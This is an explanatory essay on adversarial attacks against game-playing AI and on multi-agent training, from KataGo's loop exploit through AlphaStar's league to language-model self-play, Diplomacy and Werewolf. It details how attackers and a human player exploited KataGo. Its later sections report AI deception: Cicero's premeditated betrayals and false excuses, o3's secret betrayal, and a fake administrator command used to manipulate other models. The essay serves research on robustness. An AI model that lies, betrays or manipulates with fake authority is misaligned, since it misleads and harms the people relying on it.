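Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also tested ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper search set its traps further ahead, so KataGo's last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games against a later attacker, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

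### Beaten by a novice, copied by an expert

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker. A single rating for each player can't describe this, because a player who beats a champion would have to be rated at least close to champion strength.

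The human games were an imperfect test, because the attacker predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped the attacker much, since attacks trained on one version of KataGo often failed even against other versions.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the server's strongest KataGo bot, which other people ran. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have since used the method against several more.

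### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with loops, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. But after further training against the updated program, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program built on a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network at the time worked outwards from small neighbourhoods, which might have explained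 its trouble with large loops.

Each row below shows the results of an attacker trained to beat that particular program.

| Program | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine-round arms race | 59% | 42% |
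| Transformer program | – | 78% |

All of these attackers captured loops of stones. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search.

The arms race protected KataGo against the attackers it trained with, and in each round it soon won more than 95% of games against the current one. A new attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, then won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training this attacker took less than 5% as much computation as training KataGo. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence also gave some protection against new attackers.

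The transformer result rules out the older network design as the sole cause. It is weaker evidence that attacks take little computation, because the attacker's training, including its earlier training against KataGo, used more than four times as much computation as the transformer program's. Both the transformer program and a smaller program of the older design lost to the original attacker more often as they grew stronger during training.

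Between May 2023 and May 2024, new attackers' win rates against KataGo rose, although each attacker had used only 9% to 13% as much computation as its target. This trend is worrying, but it rests on only three versions of KataGo and on attackers that were trained differently. The developers were also devoting only a tiny share of KataGo's training to these attacks.

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could remove, or so many errors that a new attacker will always find another. The evidence is mixed. Nearly all the reliable attacks exploit loops, which suggests a small number of underlying faults. But the loops differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside, and training on some variants didn't protect KataGo against others, whereas a person who understands one variant can defend against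 them all.

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust program. Defending against a known attack takes little computation, while finding new ones took 18 times as much in their arms race. A faster way of finding weaknesses would therefore help defenders as well. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for game situations in which an agent fails, without training an attacker. Training against a varied population of opponents is another possible defense. KataGo released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and describes them as stronger than all its earlier ones, but the 2024 results are a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness.

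### What an opponent needs

Like the poker programs of 2016, KataGo played well on average but had a glaring weakness. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this flaw before. A long record of success against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence that a determined opponent couldn't find a flaw.

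A defender of AI agents could argue that the test was unfair. A person playing ten games a day would need about 280 years to play the attacker's million games, and no human champion would keep playing the same way for that long. Perhaps people have equally bad blind spots that nobody has searched for on that scale. Research cited by Tseng and colleagues hints at this outside Go, since subtle changes to images, of the kind that fool image-recognition programs, also influenced human perception.

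Pelrine's games weaken the reply, although it is right that the search needed special conditions. He beat the bot without playing a million games or having any special access to it. Somebody had to run the compute-heavy search once, on a similar program, and after that the trick was easy to pass on. A human champion who lost to it would probably be watching for loops by the second game, but the bot did not learn between its first game and its fifteenth.

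An opponent outside games would therefore need to test many approaches on the agent or a close copy, see which ones work, and use those before the agent changes. These conditions hold to widely varying degrees.

Anyone can download an open-weight language model, query it without limit and keep a copy that never changes. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can limit queries, watch for suspicious ones and release updates, though millions of people may be using the same version between updates. Customers of a shop run by an AI agent can try one story after another until they get a discount. A supplier may negotiate with a company's AI purchasing agent only twice a year, but could rehearse against the same underlying model if it is publicly available. The supplier would still have to guess the agent's instructions and price limit.

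Updating an agent helps only if the fix covers attacks nobody has tried yet. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes a long cycle in which researchers build a defence against one kind of attack and others get round it. Defences can still make attacks much less effective. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports training a language model against another model that kept looking for prompts that would make the first one misbehave. One adaptive attack's success rate fell from 45% to 7%, and another's from 62% to 25%.

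In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents rewrote both the attacks and the defences for a simulated self-driving car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. Some attacks still got through the updated defences, and in the robot test the attackers began to target the new defence itself. One run for each machine is too few to show whether attack or defence would win in the long term.

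Pelrine was helped most by the fact that the program didn't change while he attacked it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it. A purchasing agent could do a simple version of this by keeping a record of past negotiations and checking any claim that resembles an earlier bluff. But the agent would have to recognise that it had been bluffed, which is much less obvious than losing a game of Go.

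The Go results are also evidence against part of the proposed limit, because an AI system trained by reinforcement learning discovered the weakness. Given a fixed opponent and a clear score, it found a winning strategy that KataGo's human users had apparently missed for three years. An AI agent facing people would rarely have those advantages, since people who notice they are losing tend to change what they do.

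## Training against many opponents, from StarCraft to language games

KataGo had practised only against itself. A wider range of opponents might have exposed its blind spot sooner.

Opponents can do much of a verifier's job. The rules decide who won, so the result can serve as the reward. An opponent that improves along with the learner also keeps the result uncertain, which matters because a model learns nothing when all its attempts score the same. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on simple games against either a fixed Gemini model or copies of itself. Against Gemini, it won no games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384, but its gains levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. Against copies of itself, it kept winning 50–53% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. However, a model that cycled through the same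 strategies without improving overall could produce the same steady win rate.

### Going round in circles

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each new version trains only against the one before it. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version beats its predecessor, but the learner makes no progress.

Fictitious self-play damps the cycle by training each version against an equal mix of all earlier ones. If the learner starts with rock and repeats its last move when two moves are equally good, it adds three versions that play paper, then six that play scissors, then nine that play rock, and so on. New versions still cycle through the three moves, but the pool becomes more balanced.

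| Versions in the pool | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response wins, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 point |
| 10 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 28%, 36%, 36% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 32.5%, 35.1%, 32.4% | 0.026 |

A player who picks a random version from the pool before each round therefore becomes steadily less exploitable. In two-player zero-sum games, this mix of versions approaches an equilibrium. But progress is slow, and a player who always used the newest version would be as easy to beat as at the start.

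### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, a video game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, usually for about ten minutes. Each sees only part of the map and has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Strategies also form cycles. Early attacks tend to beat investment in growth, solid defence beats early attacks, and investment in growth eventually beats solid defence. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

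In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without human games reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, while one that used human data throughout reached 1,540. They say this is because the first steps towards a new strategy usually make play worse. An agent that fights well on the ground will lose more often when it first builds aircraft and uses them badly, so training discourages aircraft before the agent learns to use them.

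After the imitation stage, twelve agents trained together in a "league". The software regularly saved frozen copies of them as permanent opponents, and the league had produced almost 900 players after 44 days. It contained three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races (factions with different units), were the ones that would eventually face people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players from the whole league, and 15% on older main agents they could no longer beat and on past main exploiters.
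- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the software saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its imitation stage, so that it could find a different weakness.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. No other agent trained specifically to exploit them, so their own strategies could be fragile.

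Playing all past opponents equally often would waste many games on ones the agent always beats. The league therefore favoured difficult opponents. If w(B) is the agent's chance of beating opponent B, it met B with probability

(1 − w(B))ᵖ / Σ (1 − w(C))ᵖ,

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C, and a larger p concentrates play on the hardest. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It will play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. A rare but effective counter-strategy thus gets plenty of attention, whereas in an equal mix of hundreds of opponents the agent could ignore it at little cost. Agents that were struggling used the weight w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents near their own level.

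Smaller experiments support this design. Adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Plain self-play produced nearly as high a rating as the mix of self-play and past opponents (1,519 against 1,540), but its agents forgot more of how to beat their earlier versions. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that kept old opponents in training.

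The final agents then played 30 games with each race on the game's public servers. Their ratings placed them above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe, so up to 180 people may have ranked higher. The games tested average performance against opponents who had agreed to take part but didn't know when they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the games didn't measure how well people could exploit it in repeated play.

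Some evidence from inside the league suggests that the main agents became more robust. Main exploiters did worse against them over time. The researchers also counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. In the KataGo arms race, however, an agent could beat every attacker it had trained with and still lose to a new one.

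### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a general method of this kind, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a complete strategy, and an "oracle" is a training procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. The method repeats four steps:

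1. Play the policies in the pool against one another and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often each policy should appear as an opponent.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Different choices in step 2 give different familiar methods. Always choosing the newest policy can cause the cycle described above. Choosing all of them equally gives fictitious self-play, and choosing them in the proportions of the table's equilibrium gives double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of that pool is to play only paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is a third of each, and no new policy can improve on it. Fictitious self-play is still slightly exploitable after a thousand policies.

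Double oracle is harder to use in larger games because, in the worst case, it has to add every possible strategy before it finishes. Lanctot and colleagues note that this happens even in rock-paper-scissors. A policy trained to respond to equilibrium players can also be poorly prepared for situations those players would never bring about, so they kept a minimum share of every old policy in the mix. They found a related problem when agents learned side by side. The agents adapted to one another's habits and did worse with unfamiliar partners or opponents, especially when each could see little of its surroundings.

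A good test of these methods is to freeze the finished agent and train a new exploiter against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test in a fighting game. League training and PSRO could make agents more robust than the single-player agent they started from, but the new exploiter still won more than half its games against agents from every method, and about 94% against the league-trained agent. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and landing well-timed low kicks. AlphaStar's league may have been more thorough, but Vinyals and colleagues report no comparable test of the finished agents.

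Pelrine's fifteen games against the KataGo bot showed that an opponent can keep learning while the agent stays the same. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) addresses this problem by training a rule for changing strategy during play instead of a single fixed strategy. Each of six training rounds adds an exploiter that sees the agent's current strategy before choosing its own. However, the only games used are repeated matching pennies and the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a strategy fits in a small table.

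### Language models that play themselves

SPIRAL applied self-play to language models in three games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end, the winner gets a reward of +1 and the loser −1.

Some roles are easier than others, so Liu and colleagues keep a running average of the reward, b, for each role in each game. The advantage that drives training is

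A = R − b,

where R is the reward in the current game. Suppose the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The averages are then +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, so a win earns an advantage of +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. With a single average for both roles, which would always be zero, the model would get as much credit for winning from the easier side. In practice, training without separate averages also led the model to stop reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

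Training on the three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%. But Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and two models with further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

The trained model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.5% of the time across six games, three of them new to it, up from 18.7% before training. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6% of the time, and did better than the trained model at negotiation (46.2% against 33.2%). Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow the rules and give valid answers.

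In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated SPIRAL's procedure on four models that had first imitated a larger model's play. Self-play then added only 0.2 to 1.9 points on 13 reasoning tests. *GameSmith* also used language models to write 26 new games, and checked each one by having a second model program it independently from the same description. In the imitation stage, training on 23 game families instead of 4, with the same number of recorded games, raised the average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. These scores measure reasoning rather than success against opponents.

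### When every game ends the same way

Self-play works less well in games where players talk freely. In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to negotiate with themselves. The models' win rate against a fixed Gemini model fell sharply, even though their rising rewards and longer games looked like progress.

This happened because the players' own strategies had made the self-play games predictable, with nearly all of them ending the same way. Suppose the second player in a negotiation loses 98% of games, draws 1% and wins 1%. The average reward for that role is −0.97, so another loss has an advantage of only −1 − (−0.97) = −0.03. That loss barely changes the model, even though it is playing badly.

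Their method, DEPT, looks for two signs of this. One is low variety in the results, which they measure as

H = −(1 / log 3) Σ p log p,

where p runs over the shares of wins, draws and losses. H is 1 when the three are equally common and about 0.10 in the example. The other sign is that a fast-moving average of the reward has settled close to a slow-moving one, which means that results have stopped changing. Variety alone would be a poor guide, because results can also be one-sided for a while when a player is improving quickly.

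When both signs are present, DEPT gives the usual average little weight. It mainly compares common results with the highest average that role has ever reached, and rare results with the lowest. If the second player's highest average was +0.2, each loss in the example now has an advantage of about −1.14 instead of −0.03, which strongly pushes the model to try something else. A rare win keeps its advantage of +1.97.

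With DEPT, Qwen3-4B-Base won 32.4% of negotiations against three commercial models on average, compared with 16.8% for SPIRAL and 20.7% for the best alternative. The improvement was much smaller against the strongest opponent, GPT-5.1, where DEPT won 17.8% and SPIRAL 15.1%. On a harder version of the game that the model hadn't practised, DEPT won 15.4% and the best alternative 14.5%. So DEPT restored the training signal, but much of what the model learned didn't carry over to harder settings.

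*PopuLoRA* (2026) found a similar stall when a single model wrote its own practice problems. The model settled on problems it could already solve, long before it reached the limits of its ability. The paper proposes using a population of "teachers" and "students" instead, and rewarding each teacher for problems that are hard for the particular student it faces.

### Opponents the model has never met

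*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested more directly whether skill transfers. The researchers trained small models on three games in which players with hidden roles talk and vote, then tested the models on three other games and against an opponent not used in training. In the main setup, the model being trained played as one player alongside frozen teammates against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B.

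| Win rate of Qwen3-4B | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Practised games, familiar opponent | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| New games, familiar opponent | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| Practised games, new opponent | 46.4% | 57.2% |
| New games, new opponent | 31.9% | 37.5% |

Some skill transferred, but the gain shrank from 24 points to 6 when both the game and the opponent were new. Results on new games also varied between runs and worsened with further training. The model from a second run with the same settings won only 38.1% of new games after 180 steps, slightly less than before reinforcement learning. In the main run, 60 more steps raised the win rate on practised games to 85.6% but lowered it on new games to 44.7%.

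Transfer also depended on the role. Players in the majority team, who had to find the hidden opponents, improved about as much against the new model as against Gemma. Players with hidden roles had apparently learned what would fool Gemma in particular, because they improved from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the new model.

Self-play didn't solve the problem. After 40 steps, the model reached 68.6% on the practised games without training against Gemma, so its skill was not specific to playing copies of itself. Near step 90 it began producing endless text, and restarting the run didn't help. One fixed, stronger opponent worked better here, the reverse of SPIRAL's result, but the games and methods differ too much to show which approach is better in general. He and colleagues suggest a more diverse pool of opponents, which would address the failure of the hidden players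 more directly than self-play or a single fixed opponent.

None of the papers on these language-model experiments reports training a new exploiter against the finished agent. The matching-pennies tests give some idea of what an exploiter might find in models without the agents' special training. *Do Language Models Mix?* reports that, even when the models had access to a randomizer, an opponent fitted to their past choices won 11% more than the equilibrium payoff from Gemma 4 31B and 14% more from Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In a game with free conversation, an exploiter would have many more habits to look for.

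### From simulated opponents to people

Training of this kind needs a simulator, since even the small DEPT runs used 51,200 turns of play for each game. A language model can play the role of a company's supplier, but an agent trained against it may learn to beat the model rather than the people it stands in for, as the hidden-role players did with Gemma.

A rule for deciding who won is easier to write than a full verifier, because it only has to compare the players. For example, we can tell which negotiator ended up with more without knowing the best possible deal. But the comparison can reward the wrong thing. In the negotiation game that Wang and colleagues used, the player whose goods are worth more at the end wins. A trade that earns one player $10 and the other $15 therefore counts against the first player, although a real company would accept it. Scoring each side by its own profit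 would fix this, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, so the guarantee that fictitious self-play approaches an equilibrium wouldn't apply.

Private information is another obstacle, since an agent rarely learns what the other side was willing to pay. *EpiAgent* (2026) partly addresses this in bargaining and Kuhn poker by training a model to guess the opponent's hidden information and rewarding guesses that predict the opponent's next move. That move provides a quick check on a belief the agent can't verify directly. However, the model learns this in self-play, so its guesses could fail against people who act differently on the same information.

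Agents that train only with one another can also develop conventions. Two copies of a bargaining agent might learn that an opening price ending in 7 means "I will go no lower". This would save them time, but a human buyer would miss the signal and keep pushing. In two-player poker, equilibrium play protects an agent from people with other habits, but in bargaining both sides lose if they misunderstand each other. The hidden-role experiment produced a crude example of such drift. After 180 steps, 43% of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, up from 19%. Such talk won games against other models, but He and colleagues had no human players, so they could not tell whether people would have gone along with it.

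Human data can keep agents closer to the way people play. AlphaStar's training penalised it for straying too far from a model trained to imitate human players, and Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, also relied on human games. AlphaStar had almost a million recorded StarCraft games to learn from, but similar data on business negotiations is harder to get because companies rarely publish them. Even a full record of offers and replies wouldn't show what each side would have accepted.

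## Diplomacy, Werewolf and opponents who lie

Board games are a better source of recorded negotiations, and some combine free conversation with a clear final score. In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and compete for 34 "supply centres". The first to own 18 of them wins. Each turn, players negotiate in private, pair by pair, without being bound by their promises, and then submit secret orders that take effect simultaneously.

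Diplomacy has no dice, and its combat rules force players to negotiate. Every army or fleet has a strength of 1, and each unit that supports it adds 1. An attack on an equally strong defender fails, but with a neighbour's support it succeeds by 2 to 1. Russia can promise Turkey that support and then attack Turkey instead, and Turkey finds out only when the players reveal their orders.

Playing well requires deceiving others, detecting their deceit, and keeping a reputation that makes people want to cooperate again. The final score doesn't measure these skills separately from one another or from tactics.

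### Why self-play did badly among people

Self-play loses the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games when players can gain by cooperating. A Meta algorithm was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, even when nobody could talk, because it had learned to play in ways that clashed with the norms and expectations of potential allies. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) points out that unlimited computation wouldn't necessarily fix this.

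For example, copies of an agent might learn to leave armies on an ally's border, because every copy knows the armies will soon move on. A human ally would see a threat and look for another partner.

To address this, Meta penalised the agent for straying too far from human behaviour, as DeepMind had done with AlphaStar. The agent could still play in new ways. Professional players told *AI Finds A Way* that Diplodocus, Meta's agent for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk, often abandoned areas that people consider vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend.

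### How Cicero chose its moves and words

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. It combined a planning program with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 12.9 million messages from human games.

First, a model trained on human games predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. Cicero then adjusted these predictions for self-interest. It assumed that each player chooses a policy π (a probability for each possible action) that maximises

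u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u is the policy's expected value to that player, τ is the human-like prediction, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' policies are fixed, the solution gives each action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the action's value.

Suppose England has just agreed to withdraw a fleet. Based on the conversation, the first model predicts an 80% chance that England will withdraw and a 20% chance that it will attack. Attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England, on a scale where winning the game is worth 1. With λ = 0.5, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 23%, but with λ = 0.05 it rises to 65%. Cicero relied on this calculation to identify when a player would gain by breaking a promise, and had no separate step for judging whether a message was a lie.

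Cicero chose its own move in response to these predictions, using a smaller λ that left it freer to depart from what it had discussed. The language model then received the moves planned for Cicero and the message's recipient, and wrote a message to fit them. If the plan was to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support there. Cicero recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message.

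Finally, filters checked each draft. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third blocked messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one telling a neighbour which province Cicero was about to attack.

### Forty games online, and 24 without the disguise

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 different people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. (Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.) It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

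This is strong evidence that an AI system can play competitively in a negotiation game with people who pursue their own interests. It is weaker evidence of how the system would do against opponents who adapt to it specifically. The league hid usernames, each round of talks lasted five minutes, and Meta didn't tell players that an AI was in the game. Players could react to Cicero within a game, but they had little chance to learn its habits across games.

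*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games of Diplomacy in which the human players knew they faced an AI. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average and had only about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. Its advantage varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people, but as Italy it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for people.

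### Tactics or talk

Wongkamjan and colleagues credit these wins mainly to tactics. They asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its records. They counted persuasion as successful when a player adopted a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan, and a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move but left it out of the final orders.

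| Sender and receiver | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People persuaded one another about twice as often as Cicero persuaded them. But by the end of a game most players could tell which opponents were Cicero, so some of the gap may come from distrust of a machine rather than weak arguments. The figures for broken commitments are rough, because about half of the cases the software flagged were false alarms.

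Wongkamjan and colleagues also had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. The most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of the same program can predict each other fairly well without talking, whereas people and Cicero can't predict each other that well.

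Talk does seem to matter among people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight had weak positive correlations with gaining territory that year (0.13 to 0.24), and eventual winners used more of them than losers who held the same number of centres. Some of this may be because winning leads to more talk, since other players have good reason to talk to someone who is about to win. A more direct test of whether talk helps Cicero would be to enter a silent version against people who can still talk to one another.

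### Deceiving

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *AI Deception*, using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the attack before it made the promise, so a later change of mind can't explain this case. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

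Cicero's design suggests how it could mislead other players without any part of it being built to lie. Cicero tied its messages to the moves it planned for the current turn, but took its plans for later turns from a model that imitated people. A promise to help later if something happened was therefore only loosely connected to what Cicero would do. The filter against harmful messages also blocked some truthful warnings while letting friendly messages through. This explanation doesn't answer Park and colleagues' objection, because they define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions.

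In the 24 games, Cicero apparently broke specific commitments less often than people did, but the software couldn't detect false alliances, which were the more serious charge. On balance, Cicero did deceive people within single games, and sometimes gained from it, but its results don't show that it was better at deception than they were.

General language models have deceived other language models in similar games. In 2025 the media company Every ran matches between 18 models, with seven models and no humans in each game. Every's *AI Diplomacy* reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* describes a game in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed about to win. OpenAI's o3 led a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting it from elimination, then won the game itself. The Claude models tended to keep cooperating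 even when they needed to deceive to survive.

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested deception under more controlled conditions. They set up a position in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a given method, with 20 trials per method. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake command from an administrator, ordering the recipient to obey, worked about as often as the best of these and improved relations more than twice as much. But Mistral-Small, a small open model, played all the other countries. Few people would fall for the fake command, so the test is poor evidence about deceiving people.

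### Detecting deceit

People marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of their messages to one another. Cicero still won most of the games, partly because it was hard to persuade. People got it to adopt a new move in only 8.6% of attempts. This protected Cicero from liars, but an agent that is hard to persuade will also turn down honest offers. Checking whether a player would gain by breaking a promise is different from noticing that their story is inconsistent.

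Werewolf tests that second ability more directly. A few players are secretly werewolves, who know one another and eliminate a villager each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes someone out. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf.

Kaggle's Game Arena runs a Werewolf leaderboard for language models, with no human players. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had its two highest "equilibrium ratings". Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims, but doesn't give a number of games. Because every model plays both sides, readers can't tell from one overall rating whether a model is good at lying, at catching liars, or at both.

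Foaster ran a contest between seven models in 2025 and gave each model separate Elo ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. Each pair played ten matches, 210 in total, and GPT-5 came first overall. In one game, a villager whose role let it check one player each night correctly announced that the mayor was a werewolf. The mayor, played by a Grok model, called this a rushed accusation that would divide the village, and the villagers voted out the accuser. In another game, a village of GPT-5 agents caught the same Grok model by relying on the evidence and announcing in advance how they would vote.

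Models may be worse at detecting lies than at telling them. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the hidden-role game Among Us, cites earlier work in which reasoning models often excelled at deception but lagged at detecting it. The games could account for part of this gap, because a werewolf knows everyone's side from the start, while a villager has to work it out from what players say and how they vote. Only a comparison with people in both roles would show whether models are unusually weak at detection.

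*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on the largest contest of this kind, in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games against one another in four different settings. The contest ranked them with TrueSkill, a rating system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. In Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf with 6,214 games, a few agents made so many invalid moves that the ranking partly rewarded others for surviving these errors, and an agent could move up without catching a liar. The rankings were more trustworthy in a troop-allocation game and in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where players talk and then secretly choose whether to cooperate.

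There is evidence that models can catch other models' lies, but no evidence that they can catch people's. A person who kept playing against the same model could learn which kinds of lies it misses, much as Pelrine learned KataGo's weakness.

### Keeping a reputation over many rounds

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered conversation only in terms of moves in the current turn. It didn't model how a message would affect its relationships later in the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more often because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

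An agent also has to turn goodwill into better results. In their main benchmark, Duffy and colleagues had 13 models each play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, another small open model. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2, and o3 kept much better relations with the other countries even as its army grew. Yet o3 led Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with talk, compared with 3.1 points (p = 0.021) without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies, but this remains a guess because the comparison is between only two models.

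In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured reputation more closely in simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, each side predicted the other's next action, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

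Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. A player with even odds would win at least 8 of 12 games about one time in five, so there are too few games for this ranking to mean much, and the pattern in Claude's announcements is more informative.

| Severity of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More severe than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
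| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Claude was mostly reliable when the stakes were low and went further than it had announced when they were high. Its opponents could see this in their record of past turns, but Payne found that they failed to adapt.

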